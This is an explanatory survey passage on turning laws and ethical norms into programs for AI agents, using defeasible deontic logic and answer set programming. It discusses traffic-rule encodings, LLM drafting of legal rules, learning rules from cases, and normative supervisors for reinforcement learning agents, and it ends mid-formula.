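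A weak constraint penalizes an answer set without ruling it out. In the notation of the solver DLV, `:~ body. [w:l]` adds a penalty of w at priority level l to every answer set in which the body holds. The solver adds up the penalties at each level separately. The better of two answer sets has the lower total at the highest level where they differ. A penalty of 1 at level 3 therefore outweighs a penalty of 1,000 at level 2, while penalties at the same level can offset each other.

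### Norms as weak constraints

People can break norms, but they should not do so without need, and weak constraints have the same character. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, turned this resemblance into a general method. They start with a common core of rules, which is the same for every norm base. For each action X, the core

- guesses whether X is obligatory, written O(X), whether it is forbidden, written F(X), and whether the agent does it, written Do(X);
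- discards any answer set in which X is both obligatory and forbidden, obligatory but not done, or forbidden but done;
- charges one point at level 1 for every obligation and every prohibition.

This leaves four possibilities for each action X: the agent must do X and does it, must not do X and refrains, is free to choose and does X, or is free to choose and does not. The penalty at level 1 removes duties that no norm supports.

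The norms themselves are weak constraints at level 2 or above. For example, `:~ -O(mail). [1:2]` charges a point at level 2 if mailing the letter is not obligatory. The solver avoids this point by making it obligatory, at the price of a less important point at level 1. Other norms follow the same pattern:

| Norm | Encoding |
|---|---|
| Do a. | `:~ -O(a).` |
| Do a if c holds. | `:~ -O(a), c.` |
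| Do a or b. | `:~ -O(a), -O(b).` |
| Do a unless e holds. | `:~ -O(a), not e.` |
| If you fail to do a, do b. | `:~ -Do(a), -O(b).` |
| Do a and b, where one without the other is pointless. | `:~ not both.` with `both :- O(a), O(b).` |

Hatschka (2022) points out in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* that without the auxiliary statement `both`, an all-or-nothing duty with n parts would need 2ⁿ − 1 weak constraints, one for each combination of unmet parts.

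The programmer first sorts the norms into these types and works out which actions exclude each other. The programmer then assigns priorities, with level 2 for the least important norms, level 3 for those directly above them, and so on. If several minor duties together should count as much as a major one, the programmer puts them all on the same level and uses weights to balance them. For example, three duties of weight 1 balance one duty of weight 3. Finally, the programmer adds a constraint for each pair of incompatible actions, and any facts about how actions are related, such as that running involves moving.

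With `go` for going to the neighbours' aid and `tell` for announcing the visit, Hatschka's encoding of Chisholm's puzzle has this form:

```
act(go).  act(tell).
:~ -O(go).               [1:2]
:~ Do(go), -O(tell).     [1:2]
:~ -Do(go), -F(tell).    [1:2]
-Do(go).
```

The last line states that Jones does not go. The core requires obligatory actions to happen, so it rules out O(go), and every answer set receives a penalty of at least one point at level 2. The third norm adds another point unless Jones is forbidden to tell his neighbours that he is coming. The single best answer set therefore forbids him to tell them, which is the sensible result.

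DDL also derives this prohibition, but it keeps the duty to go, which Jones has violated. Hatschka's answer set no longer contains that duty. "Obligatory" here means roughly "part of the best course of action still available", so a program must check the remaining penalty to determine whether Jones did anything wrong.

Hatschka's thesis covers twelve puzzles. In Ross's paradox, standard deontic logic infers from a duty to mail a letter that one ought to mail it or burn it, but the ASP version does not. In Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must rush a child to hospital. Giving the second duty a higher priority level resolves the conflict. Sartre's dilemma, with equally strong duties to meet and not to meet Mary, has two best answer sets. Hatschka regards this as an advantage for an agent with its own goals, which can pick whichever option suits its task.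 Forrester's puzzle comes out correctly even with an explicit rule that whoever kills gently kills, because the rule links the two acts without affecting the two duties.

The method has no operator for permission. An exception is a condition inside the norm it limits, so a new prohibition can remove an old permission unless the programmer repeats the exception in the new norm. Hatschka and colleagues also note that intricate norm bases lead to large programs, and that the weights and levels make all norms comparable, even where people might find them incommensurable. Duties to maintain a condition are also awkward. "See to it that the child stays dry" rules out getting the child wet, and can also require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming.

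### The delivery robot's norms in ASP

The fence puzzle of Prakken and Sergot closely resembles the rules for the delivery robot. A cottage must have no fence; if it has one, the fence must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. Hatschka and colleagues attach the seaside exception to the first two norms, since a permitted fence can be any colour. The robot's case differs here, because it has to go slowly in the cycle lane even when a blocked road permits it to be there. Only the ban gets the exception:

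```
act(lane).  act(slow).
blocked :- lorry.
:~ -F(lane), not blocked.    [1:2]
:~ Do(lane), -O(slow).       [1:2]
```

Each of the two actions has four possibilities, so there are 16 candidate answer sets. The table gives their costs on a clear road, with level 2 before level 1. Each entry in the last column covers two candidates, one where the robot goes slowly and one where it does not.

| | It must go slowly, and does | It must not go slowly, and does not | It has no duty about speed |
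|---|---|---|---|
| The lane is forbidden, and the robot stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | **0, 1** |
| The robot is free, and stays out | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The robot is free, and enters | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| The robot must enter, and does | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

The best candidates cost (0, 1). The robot has to stay out of the lane and may drive at either speed.

Suppose the robot skids into the lane. The programmer adds the fact `Do(lane)`, which eliminates the first two rows. Of the remaining candidates, the one with the lowest penalty, (1, 1), requires the robot to go slowly. As with Jones, the broken prohibition is no longer in the answer set, but it still accounts for one penalty point at level 2.

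A parked lorry switches off the ban, so the level 2 costs in the last three rows fall by one. Staying out with no duties now has a cost of (0, 0). Entering slowly has a cost of (0, 1), even though it breaks no norm, because the core adds a cost for the duty to go slowly. A solver that returns only the best answer sets will therefore never send the robot into the lane, and the permission has no effect on behaviour, as under the high penalty in the RL example. Hatschka's version of the Good Samaritan puzzle has the same problem. Its norms do not forbid mugging, yet no best answer set contains a mugging, since that would create a duty to help the victim. To avoid the problem, a program can test each action in turn and ignore the level 1 costs. The detour and the slow trip through the lane then both have zero cost.

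The duty to make way for an ambulance becomes `:~ -O(lane), ambulance. [1:3]`. This duty has a higher level than the ban, so the robot must pull into the lane and go slowly there. If the programmer forgets to rank the duty higher and leaves it at level 2, the two options tie at that level. The penalties at level 1 then break the tie in favour of staying put, whereas DDL would leave the robot free to do either.

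Weights also let one norm take priority over another only up to a limit, which DDL's rankings cannot do. Suppose breaking the ambulance norm carries a penalty of 4 at level 2, while entering the lane carries a penalty of 1 for breaking the ban and 1 more for each cyclist in the lane. The robot then gives way to the ambulance if there are up to two cyclists and stays out of the lane if there are four or more. With three cyclists, the penalties are equal and either action is optimal. Someone still has to choose the weight of the ambulance norm.

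Cabalar and Moar's program deolingo offers another way to write the norms. It adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission to clingo, a widely used ASP solver:

```
&default_prohibition{lane}.
&permitted{lane}   :- blocked.
&obligatory{slow}  :- lane.
```

The answer set programming (ASP) encoding makes the permission explicit, and a robot that skids into the lane is still subject to the prohibition it has broken. The encoding is based on a logic by Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre. *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* introduces this logic and shows that every theory in it reduces to ASP. The logic allows the same thing to be both obligatory and forbidden only once the facts show which of the two duties the agent has violated. Until then, a direct conflict leaves the program with no answer set. An optional mode turns this rule into a weak constraint, which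 helps the programmer find the conflicting norms.

### Running DDL on an ASP solver

A programmer does not have to choose between the two languages. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, implements DDL as an ASP meta-program, which is a program that treats the rules of another language as data. The robot's speed rule, `lane ⇒O slow`, becomes two lines:

```
prescriptiveRule(r3, slow).
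applicable(r3, slow) :- defeasible(lane).
```

The first line records that r3 is a rule for an obligation to go slowly. The second makes r3 applicable if the reasoner can defeasibly prove that the robot is in the lane. A fixed set of ASP rules implements DDL's proof method for any norm base.

The software's documentation, *Implementation of Defeasible Logic and Defeasible Deontic Logic in ASP (clingo)*, also covers compensation. Each link in a compensation chain, such as the one from late payment to 5 per cent interest, becomes a fact that includes its position. The deontic part accepts only defeasible rules, so the robot's defeater r2 would have to be rewritten as a permissive rule. With this translation, DDL determines what the norms require, and the programmer can add ordinary ASP rules to the same program, for instance to choose a route.

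### Policies with penalties

Gelfond and Lobo took a similar approach in 2008 with their Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL). A policy in AOPL consists of readable statements, and its meaning is fixed by a translation into ASP. The robot's norms could look like this:

```
d1: normally ¬permitted(enterLane)
d2: normally  permitted(enterLane)  if blocked
r3: obl(¬driveFast)                 if inLane
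    prefer(d2, d1)
```

The word "normally" marks a defeasible rule, and `prefer` ranks one such rule above another. Strict rules like r3 always override conflicting defeasible rules. If the programmer forgot to rank d1 and d2, a blocked road would produce two answer sets, one with the permission and one with the prohibition. Researchers who use AOPL treat such ambiguity as a flaw in the policy and have built tools to detect it. In an unambiguous policy, each single action is explicitly permitted (strong permission), explicitly prohibited, or neither (weak permission).

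AOPL does not link prohibitions to obligations automatically, so a policy can make an action obligatory without permitting it. Programmers who want the usual link have to add it as a pair of rules.

An agent sometimes has no acceptable plan that complies with every rule. In 2023, Harders and Inclezan proposed a "risky" mode for emergencies, in which the agent picks the shortest plan and disregards the policy. This mode does not distinguish between slight speeding and driving through a group of pedestrians. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) therefore attaches penalties to the rules. In its traffic example, speeding carries a penalty of 1 to 3 points, depending on the excess speed, and entering a closed road carries 3. The agent incurs a penalty at every time step at which it breaks an applicable rule, and an action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties.

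Weak constraints then rank the plans. Minimizing the total penalty takes priority over minimizing travel time in normal operation, and the order is reversed in an emergency. One journey in the example leads past a closed road and a stopped school bus. The emergency plan takes 30 units of time and collects 15 penalty points, mostly for speeding at up to 85 miles per hour. The normal plan follows a longer route and waits for the bus, taking 67 units of time and collecting no points.

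In an emergency, the agent puts time first, so it will accept any number of ordinary penalty points to save even a little time. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a hard constraint against violations that could harm people, such as failing to stop for pedestrians. For cases where every option harms someone, they suggest a weak constraint at the highest priority level instead. The agent can still break rules that these constraints don't cover. In one scenario, the emergency agent stops for pedestrians at a crossing but approaches them at 85 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone.

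The tests used two small simulated domains. In the first, an agent moves through nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination. The new system found plans of the same length as the older one in all 14 scenarios, in under half a second instead of two to four seconds. In the second, a car crosses a grid of streets and also has to choose its speed. The older system was faster in this domain, taking 0.6 to 1.8 seconds against 3.6 to 18.6, but its plans were worse. They ignored pedestrians in risky mode, and in normal mode they sometimes had the car driving at 5 miles per hour where the limit was 25. A revised version that skips physically impossible actions took between 2.6 and 6 seconds.

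These results concern planning with a known map and predictable effects, and involve no learning. Tummala and Inclezan chose the penalties for illustration and leave it to experts in ethics and traffic to set real ones.

### Choosing between DDL and ASP

| | DDL | ASP |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Defeaters, permissive rules and rankings, separate from the norm they limit | Default negation inside the norm; deolingo and AOPL add explicit permissions |
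| Conflicts | The stronger rule prevails; unranked rules block each other | Levels and weights decide; ties can produce several answer sets |
| Secondary duties | The violated duty and the secondary one both hold | In Hatschka's method the violated duty disappears and leaves a cost; deolingo keeps both |
| Optimisation | None | Built in, through weak constraints |
| Planning | One moment at a time | Sequences of actions over numbered time steps |
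| Explanation | A log of applicable and defeated rules | Plain weak constraints give only costs; AOPL with penalties names the broken rules, and deolingo prints derivations |
| Worst-case cost | Proportional to the size of the theory | Exponential with all known methods |

Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues compared DDL and ASP on three legal examples in *Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice* (2018). In one example, a defendant is presumed innocent, and there is equally reliable evidence for and against the defendant's responsibility. The DDL prover SPINdle set the conflicting evidence aside and concluded that the defendant was not guilty and was entitled to compensation. The ASP program contained a contradiction, so it had no answer set and gave no verdict. The difference depends partly on how each system is set up. SPINdle can also let an unresolved conflict spread to later conclusions,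 in which case it reaches no verdict either. An ASP programmer could write the two inferences as weak constraints and get two answer sets, one for each version of events.

For a software licence that bans publishing test results, the encodings in both languages produced the same duties. A licensee who had published without approval had to remove the material but could go on using the product. The ASP version was clumsier because the programmer had to write obligations into the names of statements, such as `obl_not_publish`. Batsakis and colleagues expect such encodings to take more work to update when the law changes. One of the researchers, Governatori, helped to develop DDL. The comparison also predates deolingo and Hatschka's method, which both reduce this disadvantage.

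The third example was a set of US drug-reporting regulations with 96 rules, and every reasoner finished within about 0.3 seconds. Their worst-case complexity still differs. For a program with disjunctions, a solver has to find a candidate and also rule out every smaller one, which puts the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, above the already hard class NP. The traffic experiments suggest that solving time becomes noticeable when the solver plans ahead. With eleven possible speeds per road, the first version of Tummala and Inclezan's system needed 12 to 19 seconds to find a six-step plan, which is too slow for an agent that must choose a new action every second.

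## How does a law or a moral rule become a program?

DDL and ASP both start from rules already written in symbols. To translate an English sentence into such rules, a programmer needs knowledge that the sentence does not contain, such as what counts as eating in Pac-Man or as a safe distance on a Queensland road.

### From "eat" to "move north"

In the encoding by Neufeld and colleagues, the norm "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" becomes a single DDL rule:

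```
vegan:  ⇒O  ¬eat
```

This rule alone has no effect on the agent, because "eat" is not one of Pac-Man's actions. He can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. The programmer has to add the fact, known to any player, that Pac-Man eats a ghost when the ghost is scared and the two end up in the same cell.

Constitutive norms supply this knowledge. Moving north counts as eating the ghost if the ghost is scared and in "north range". If Pac-Man is in cell (i, j), moving north takes him to (i, j + 1). A ghost is in north range if it is one step away from that cell, since it might move there too. The published definition requires a distance of exactly one step, which omits a ghost already in the destination cell, so Neufeld and colleagues presumably mean "at most one step". Each of the other four actions needs its own range.

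The programmer then turns the norm around. If moving north counts as eating, a ban on eating implies a ban on moving north:

```
range:  pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5)        →C  inNorthRange
north:  scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat)  ⇒O  ¬North
```

The last rule has O(¬eat) as a condition, so the ban on moving north no longer applies if the programmer deletes the vegan rule or an exception defeats it. The programmer can therefore change the norms without editing the description of the game.

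At every step, a translation program turns the current state into a new set of facts that record where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whether a ghost is scared. It leaves out the food pellets, because no norm involves them, and the walls, because another part of the agent has already ruled out impossible moves. It then adds the range rules for Pac-Man's current cell.

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3), a scared ghost is at (2, 5), and there are no walls nearby. The reasoner derives inNorthRange from the range rule, O(¬eat) from the vegan rule, and O(¬North) from both. The other four actions remain weakly permitted. Pac-Man goes east to (3, 3), and the ghost moves down to (2, 4). The ghost is now one step from both the cell north of Pac-Man and the cell west of him, so the new theory forbids moving north or west.

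If the ghost had not been scared, the reasoner would not have derived a ban in either position. Running into the ghost would then lose the game, but the learned policy is meant to avoid that.

### A traffic law in DDL

The word "eat" has an exact meaning in Pac-Man because programmers wrote the game. Legislators write for human readers. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, encoded the Australian state's rules on overtaking so that a self-driving car could work out whether it may pass another vehicle. They did the encoding by hand in four steps:

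1. Name the atoms, which are the simple statements that can be true or false. The names follow fixed patterns such as subject, predicate and object, as in `driver_IsOvertaking_vehicle`.
2. Identify the norms. "Must not" indicates a prohibition, and "means" indicates a constitutive norm.
3. Arrange the atoms into conditions and conclusions.
4. Write the result as DDL rules and rank them.

Rule 143(2) concerns vehicles that display a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. A driver must not pass such a vehicle on the right if it is signalling right and is either turning right or making a U-turn from the centre of the road, "unless it is safe to do so". In the notation of the earlier sections, this is roughly:

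```
t1:  sign, signalRight, turningRight      ⇒O  ¬passRight
t2:  sign, signalRight, uTurnFromCentre   ⇒O  ¬passRight
t3:  sign, signalRight, safe              ⇒P  passRight
t3 > t1,  t3 > t2
```

The "or" produces two prohibitions, and the "unless" produces a permission, t3, that outranks them. The encoder also has to check the rest of the traffic code, because t3 would block any other ban on passing that does not outrank it. Rule 140 forbids overtaking without a clear view of approaching traffic, so the encoder must rank that prohibition above t3. Otherwise the exception in rule 143 would also excuse a driver without that view.

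The reasoner still needs a way to determine whether overtaking is "safe". Lawyers call such terms open-textured because nobody can list in advance all the situations they cover. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their system in a driving simulator, which provides the position, speed and signals of each vehicle every twentieth of a second. For each atom, they wrote database queries and a test that determines whether the atom is true. To decide whether it is safe to overtake, for example, the program checks the car's distance from the other vehicle and whether the car can safely change lanes, using criteria from traffic research. This removes the open texture from the program only because the person who wrote the test decided what counts as safe.

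Even plain words require such decisions. The program counts a vehicle in lane k of an n-lane road as "on the centre of the road" if k is at least n/k, rounded down, and k is less than n. Lane 2 of a three-lane road passes this test. On a two-lane road, lane 1 fails the first condition and lane 2 fails the second, so no vehicle is ever on the centre of the road. If t2 relies on this test, the ban on passing a vehicle that makes a U-turn can never apply on a two-lane road, and a reader could not tell this from t2.

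In one simulated manoeuvre, the car's goal is to overtake a long vehicle that is turning right. The five traffic rules that apply contain 38 atoms in total. Bhuiyan and colleagues analyse a moment when the reasoner has the fact that the car can overtake safely, but not the fact that it has a clear view of approaching traffic. The reasoner derives that overtaking on the right is forbidden. When they add the missing fact, it derives that overtaking is permitted.

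Bhuiyan and colleagues then compared the system's verdicts with human judgement. They made videos of 40 manoeuvres, and four driving instructors and six ordinary drivers, from a pool of 32 participants, judged each one. The values were far from the system's thresholds in 16 manoeuvres and close to them in the other 24. For instance, if the system required a distance of 10 metres, 1 or 20 metres was a clear case and 9 or 11 metres was a borderline one.

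| | Agreement on whether the manoeuvre was legal | Agreement on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline cases | 59% | 59% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent agreement on legality. The result for clear cases suggests that the thresholds are roughly where drivers would put them. The borderline result was intended to be low, and it can't show whether 10 metres is a better threshold than 12. The participants also understood the traffic rules differently from one another, so they are an imperfect standard. The system does not yet run in real time.

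*Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, extends the logic itself with time and with obligations in which the person in charge of an event can differ from whoever carries it out. This distinction is useful when a car drives itself and a passenger misbehaves.

### Do two encoders write the same program?

If encoding involves so many decisions, two competent people may encode the same law differently. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested this with legally trained participants, who each encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in DDL. The three encoders first worked independently. They then agreed on a common set of terms and wrote the rules independently again. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*,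 summarise how far the encodings agreed:

| | Identical terms | Terms with the same meaning | Identical rules | Rules with the same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working independently | 0–10% | about 50% | 0% | about 3% |
| After agreeing on terms | 30–56% | 85% | 10–30% | 26–53% |

Most of the initial disagreement about terms was superficial, since a shared vocabulary removed much of it. Disagreement about rules was more persistent, and even in the second round, about half or more of the rules had no counterpart with the same meaning.

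One reply is that encoders need a common method. Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, applied the four steps from the traffic study to copyright law and reported a significant improvement over the earlier experiment. However, the paper shows that its five patterns for naming atoms still let an encoder turn "the author was a qualified person" into either `Author_Was_Qualified_Person` or `Qualified_Person_Author`. A DDL reasoner treats these as unrelated statements, even though they mean the same thing to a human reader. A rule that requires the second atom will therefore not apply if other rules have derived only the first.

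A shared method also does not remove the need for interpretation. The Copyright Act describes copyright as the "exclusive right" to do certain things, such as reproducing a work. Bhuiyan and colleagues encode this as two norms, a permission for the owner and a prohibition for everyone else. The prohibition is only implied by the word "exclusive", so an encoder who translated the sentence literally might write only the permission, and the program would not prohibit others from copying the work.

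For this reason, researchers have come to doubt literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded an Australian statute on financial products, write that people once saw legal coding as a largely one-to-one exercise, while current research explores different strategies of interpretation.

Whether two encodings give the same verdicts matters more than whether they look alike, since very different rules can agree on every case and a small difference between rules can change an important verdict. *Explainability by design* (2025) therefore makes test scenarios part of the coding process. The encoder writes rules for a fragment of law, then runs them on a set of cases to check the conclusions. These tests can reveal a missing prohibition or a rule that never applies, but only if the set includes a scenario that exposes the error.

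### Language models as drafters

Encoding is also slow. Horner and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that an experienced encoder manages four or five pages a day and risks burnout. They tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could write the first draft of an encoding.

The source text was the part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code that deals with complaints. A language model split it into short passages. Other models then translated the passages into defeasible deontic logic (DDL), using step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. The translations were compared with human-written rules for the same 22 passages.

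Horner and colleagues graded the drafts with six questions. The first is whether the rules cover everything in the passage. The remaining five concern each rule separately:

- Is its syntax valid?
- Is its meaning correct?
- Is it correctly labelled as an obligation, prohibition or permission?
- Are its conditions appropriate?
- Are the names of its atoms meaningful and, where appropriate, reused?

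A rule earns a fifth of a point for each "yes", but the count stops at the first "no". The score for a passage l, with the set of rules R(l), is

S(l) = m(l) × (average score of the rules in R(l)),

where m(l) is 1 if the rules cover the whole passage and 0.5 if they do not. For example, a rule that is correct except that it turns a permission into an obligation scores 2/5. If the only other rule for the passage is perfect, the average is 0.7, and if the draft also omits part of the passage, the final score is 0.35.

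The penalty for omissions is justified because one missing rule can change what the whole set allows. For example, one passage says that a company may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain clauses. A draft contained four correct permissions to close a complaint but no general prohibition on closing one. Under those rules, a company could close any complaint without meeting either condition.

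Horner and colleagues also counted how many of the drafted rules matched a human-written rule in both its conditions and its conclusion. Precision is the share of drafted rules with a match, and recall is the share of the 52 human-written rules that the draft reproduced.

| Model and method | Rules drafted | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
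| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| o4-mini, all passages at once | 47 | 36 | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4o after extra training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 to name the atoms, then GPT-4o to write the rules | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

The models always chose the right label for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but even the best drafts fully reproduced only 36 of the 52 rules. An older system by Dragoni and colleagues, which relied on hand-written grammar rules and manual supervision, reached 59 per cent precision and 67 per cent recall. The figures are not directly comparable, because Dragoni and colleagues counted only 36 human-written rules in the same text.

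Precision probably understates the quality of the drafts, because each human-written rule can match only one drafted rule. For one passage, the experts wrote three rules and the models typically wrote six, in more detail, so at least three counted as errors. In another passage, the experts overlooked a duty towards customers who ask for urgent treatment, and some models lost precision because they included it.

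These scores only partly capture the drafts' other faults. The models seldom reused an atom from one passage to the next. Where the experts always wrote `resolvable15Days`, the models produced variants such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, which a reasoner can't connect. When Horner and colleagues supplied a list of earlier names, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. Cross-references failed for a similar reason. The permission to close a complaint after complying with clause 8.2.1(c) had a suitable condition, but none of the rules for that clause made it true.

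Horner and colleagues also left a superiority relation out of the drafts because the text rarely needed one. But a worked example in their prompt shows why it matters. One rule obliges certain companies to keep personal information confidential, and another obliges a company to disclose it when the telecommunications ombudsman asks. If both apply and neither is stronger, DDL derives neither duty, so the company may choose whether to answer the ombudsman.

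The study used models from early 2025 and a few pages of one document, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In later work, *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking*, Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner warn of significant risks to accuracy and logical consistency, and propose a pipeline to reduce them. Steffes and Sasdelli discuss negated conditionals as a challenge for language models in the December 2025 workshop proceedings edited by Satoh, Borges and colleagues. A translator who confuses "it is not the case that drivers must stop if the light is yellow" with "if the light is yellow, drivers must not stop" changes the law, because the first only denies a duty to stop, while the second prohibits stopping.

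AXAIS, a project that runs from December 2024 to November 2028, partly funded the study by Horner and colleagues. Ciabattoni leads the project with the philosopher John Horty and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. According to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, the project aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. It also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers infer a rule from earlier cases.

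### Learning rules from cases

Sometimes there is no precise text to translate. A company's code of ethics may require staff to be honest and accurate without specifying what this means in a conversation with a customer. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi argue that experts cannot write rules for every such situation in advance. They propose that people judge individual cases and that a program infer the rules from those judgments.

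Their method is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. In their illustration, a customer asks about a product, and the employee praises it as environmentally friendly although this is irrelevant. The program receives three answers that a person has judged unethical and two that the person has judged acceptable, along with facts about each. It then works in three steps:

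1. It notes what it has to explain, namely that the three answers are unethical.
2. For each of them, it collects every available fact that could serve as a condition.
3. It replaces the particular answers with a variable and looks for a short rule that covers the unethical answers and none of the acceptable ones.

After less than two seconds, the program produced this ASP rule:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
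```

In other words, an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant. A manager can read this rule and object to it, which is the main advantage over a neural network trained on the same judgements. But the five examples don't show that both conditions matter. All three unethical answers were sensitive and irrelevant, and both acceptable answers were relevant and not sensitive. The rule "every sensitive slogan is unethical" would fit them just as well. To distinguish the two rules, the program would need another example, such as a sensitive slogan that is relevant to the customer's question. A person also had to label each slogan as sensitive or relevant before the learning began, and that labelling involved much of the ethical judgement.

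*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns norms from the behaviour of experts instead of from verdicts. An RL agent looks for actions that would earn a high reward but that the experts never take, since a norm may forbid them. Inductive logic programming generalises from these actions to a readable rule, the system changes the agent's reward to penalise breaking the rule, and the cycle repeats. In a traffic simulator, the agent learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on red.

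Deane and Ray then put a pothole in the road and added demonstrations in which experts drive around it. If the ban on leaving the road had been absolute, the agent could not have reached its goal. Since newer rules have larger penalties, the agent learned to leave the road briefly and avoid the pothole. This resembles an exception, but the agent still incurs the older penalty for leaving the road. It chooses the violation with the smaller penalty, whereas under a strong permission it would commit no violation. A person can also step in during learning to reject a rule or suggest an example that reveals an exception. The evidence so far is a small case study without figures on how often the agent breaks norms.

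The third approach gives the agent a teacher. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may bump into people on the bridge and push them into the river, and anyone in the water will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent begins without moral rules. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a default rule to its theory:

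- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

These rules are defeasible, as in Horty's account of reasons, which the thesis follows. When the duties conflict, the agent also learns from the judge's feedback which one takes priority. It can then apply the rules in any situation with the same morally relevant facts. A separate learned component carries out the rescue.

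In the experiments, the agent learned rules from feedback and followed them, but the judge giving the feedback was a rule-based program, so the agent recovered rules that a programmer had already written. Human judges might contradict each other, or themselves. The agent's behavior on the bridge also depends heavily on how its rules are ranked. An agent that ranks rescue above the ban on pushing may shove one person into dangerous water to reach another. Dargasz regards this as arguably justifiable, but also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. Many people would want to know how likely the rescue is to succeed and whether the agent can also save the person it pushed.

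### Is ethics a list of rules?

Some philosophers think that any such set of rules misses what matters in ethics. Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, holds that a good person has a practised sense of what a situation calls for. Honesty, on this view, includes knowing when a blunt remark would be cruel and being moved by the right concerns. An RL agent that spares ghosts because of a rule or a penalty has neither this sense nor these concerns.

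Particularists argue similarly that whether a reason counts for or against an action depends on the case. Pleasure usually counts in an action's favour, but a bully's enjoyment of another child's tears counts against it. Defeasible logic can represent this as a rule with an exception. Particularists reply that each exception can have further exceptions, without end. The dispute is whether a manageable list of rules can ever be good enough. Defeasible logic makes the list easier to extend, because adding an exception does not require rewriting the old rules. But until someone notices that an exception is missing, the agent follows an incomplete rule.

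Researchers have two replies. One is to aim only at compliance with norms, as Neufeld and colleagues do. This is a good answer for following a traffic code, since the law requires drivers to stop at a red light whatever their character. It is weaker for an agent that cares for elderly people, where most of what matters is not in any code.

The other reply is to learn from cases. Dyoub and colleagues recommend combining general principles with judgements about particular situations. Dargasz observes that no ethical theory is widely accepted, and that rewards based on outcomes implicitly favour consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. If an agent learns reasons from feedback, its designers do not have to choose a theory first. This does not fully answer the objection, because the agent still learns a set of rules, and those rules can only use concepts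 that the programmer has provided. For example, an agent without the concept of humiliation cannot learn a rule against humiliating people, however many verdicts it is given.

One advantage of explicit rules is that an outsider can read them and point to the one that is wrong. A machine that had good moral judgement instead of rules might need fewer corrections, but it would be harder to tell whether its judgement was good.

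### Who chooses the norms?

In the Pac-Man experiments, the researchers choose the norms, and their choice has no consequences outside the game. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers and machine ethicists have the right to choose norms for real systems. They leave the question open, but they keep the norm base separate from the learned policy so that an authority can replace the norms. They also point out that social and ethical norms change over time, so this authority would still be needed after the system is in use.

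The legislature has authority over traffic rules, but it wrote only "safe", and the encoder supplied the test for what counts as safe. Horner and colleagues note that only the courts can give an authentic interpretation of a law, and that they do so only for provisions that come up in a dispute. Most of an encoder's decisions will never have a court ruling to support them.

When the rules come from cases, whoever supplies the cases in effect chooses the rules. In the system by Dyoub and colleagues, this is the person who labels the employees' answers, and a company that profits from misleading slogans may label them leniently. Symplex learns from drivers whose behaviour counts as expert, so if they all share a bad habit, it can't learn the norm that the habit breaks. Dargasz suggests that a group of stakeholders could act as the moral judge. The group would still need a way to settle disagreements,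 because the agent needs a single ranking of its duties before it reaches the bridge.

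## How does a reasoner correct a trained agent at each step?

The most direct use of a finished norm base is to filter the choices of an agent that has already learned its task. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a filter with DDL in 2021, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and tested it at greater length a year later. Their normative supervisor limits the actions the agent can choose from without changing its learned policy.

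### The control loop

At every step of the game, the program goes through the same sequence:

1. Observe: the agent registers its state and lists the moves open to it.
2. Translate: the supervisor turns this information into facts and adds the rules of the norm base.
3. Prove: SPINdle derives what the resulting theory obliges and forbids.
4. Remove: the supervisor deletes every action that the theory forbids.
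5. Choose: the policy picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

Let A(s) be the set of possible actions in state s, and Th(s) the theory for that state. The compliant actions are

C(s) = {a in A(s) : Th(s) does not prove O(¬a)},

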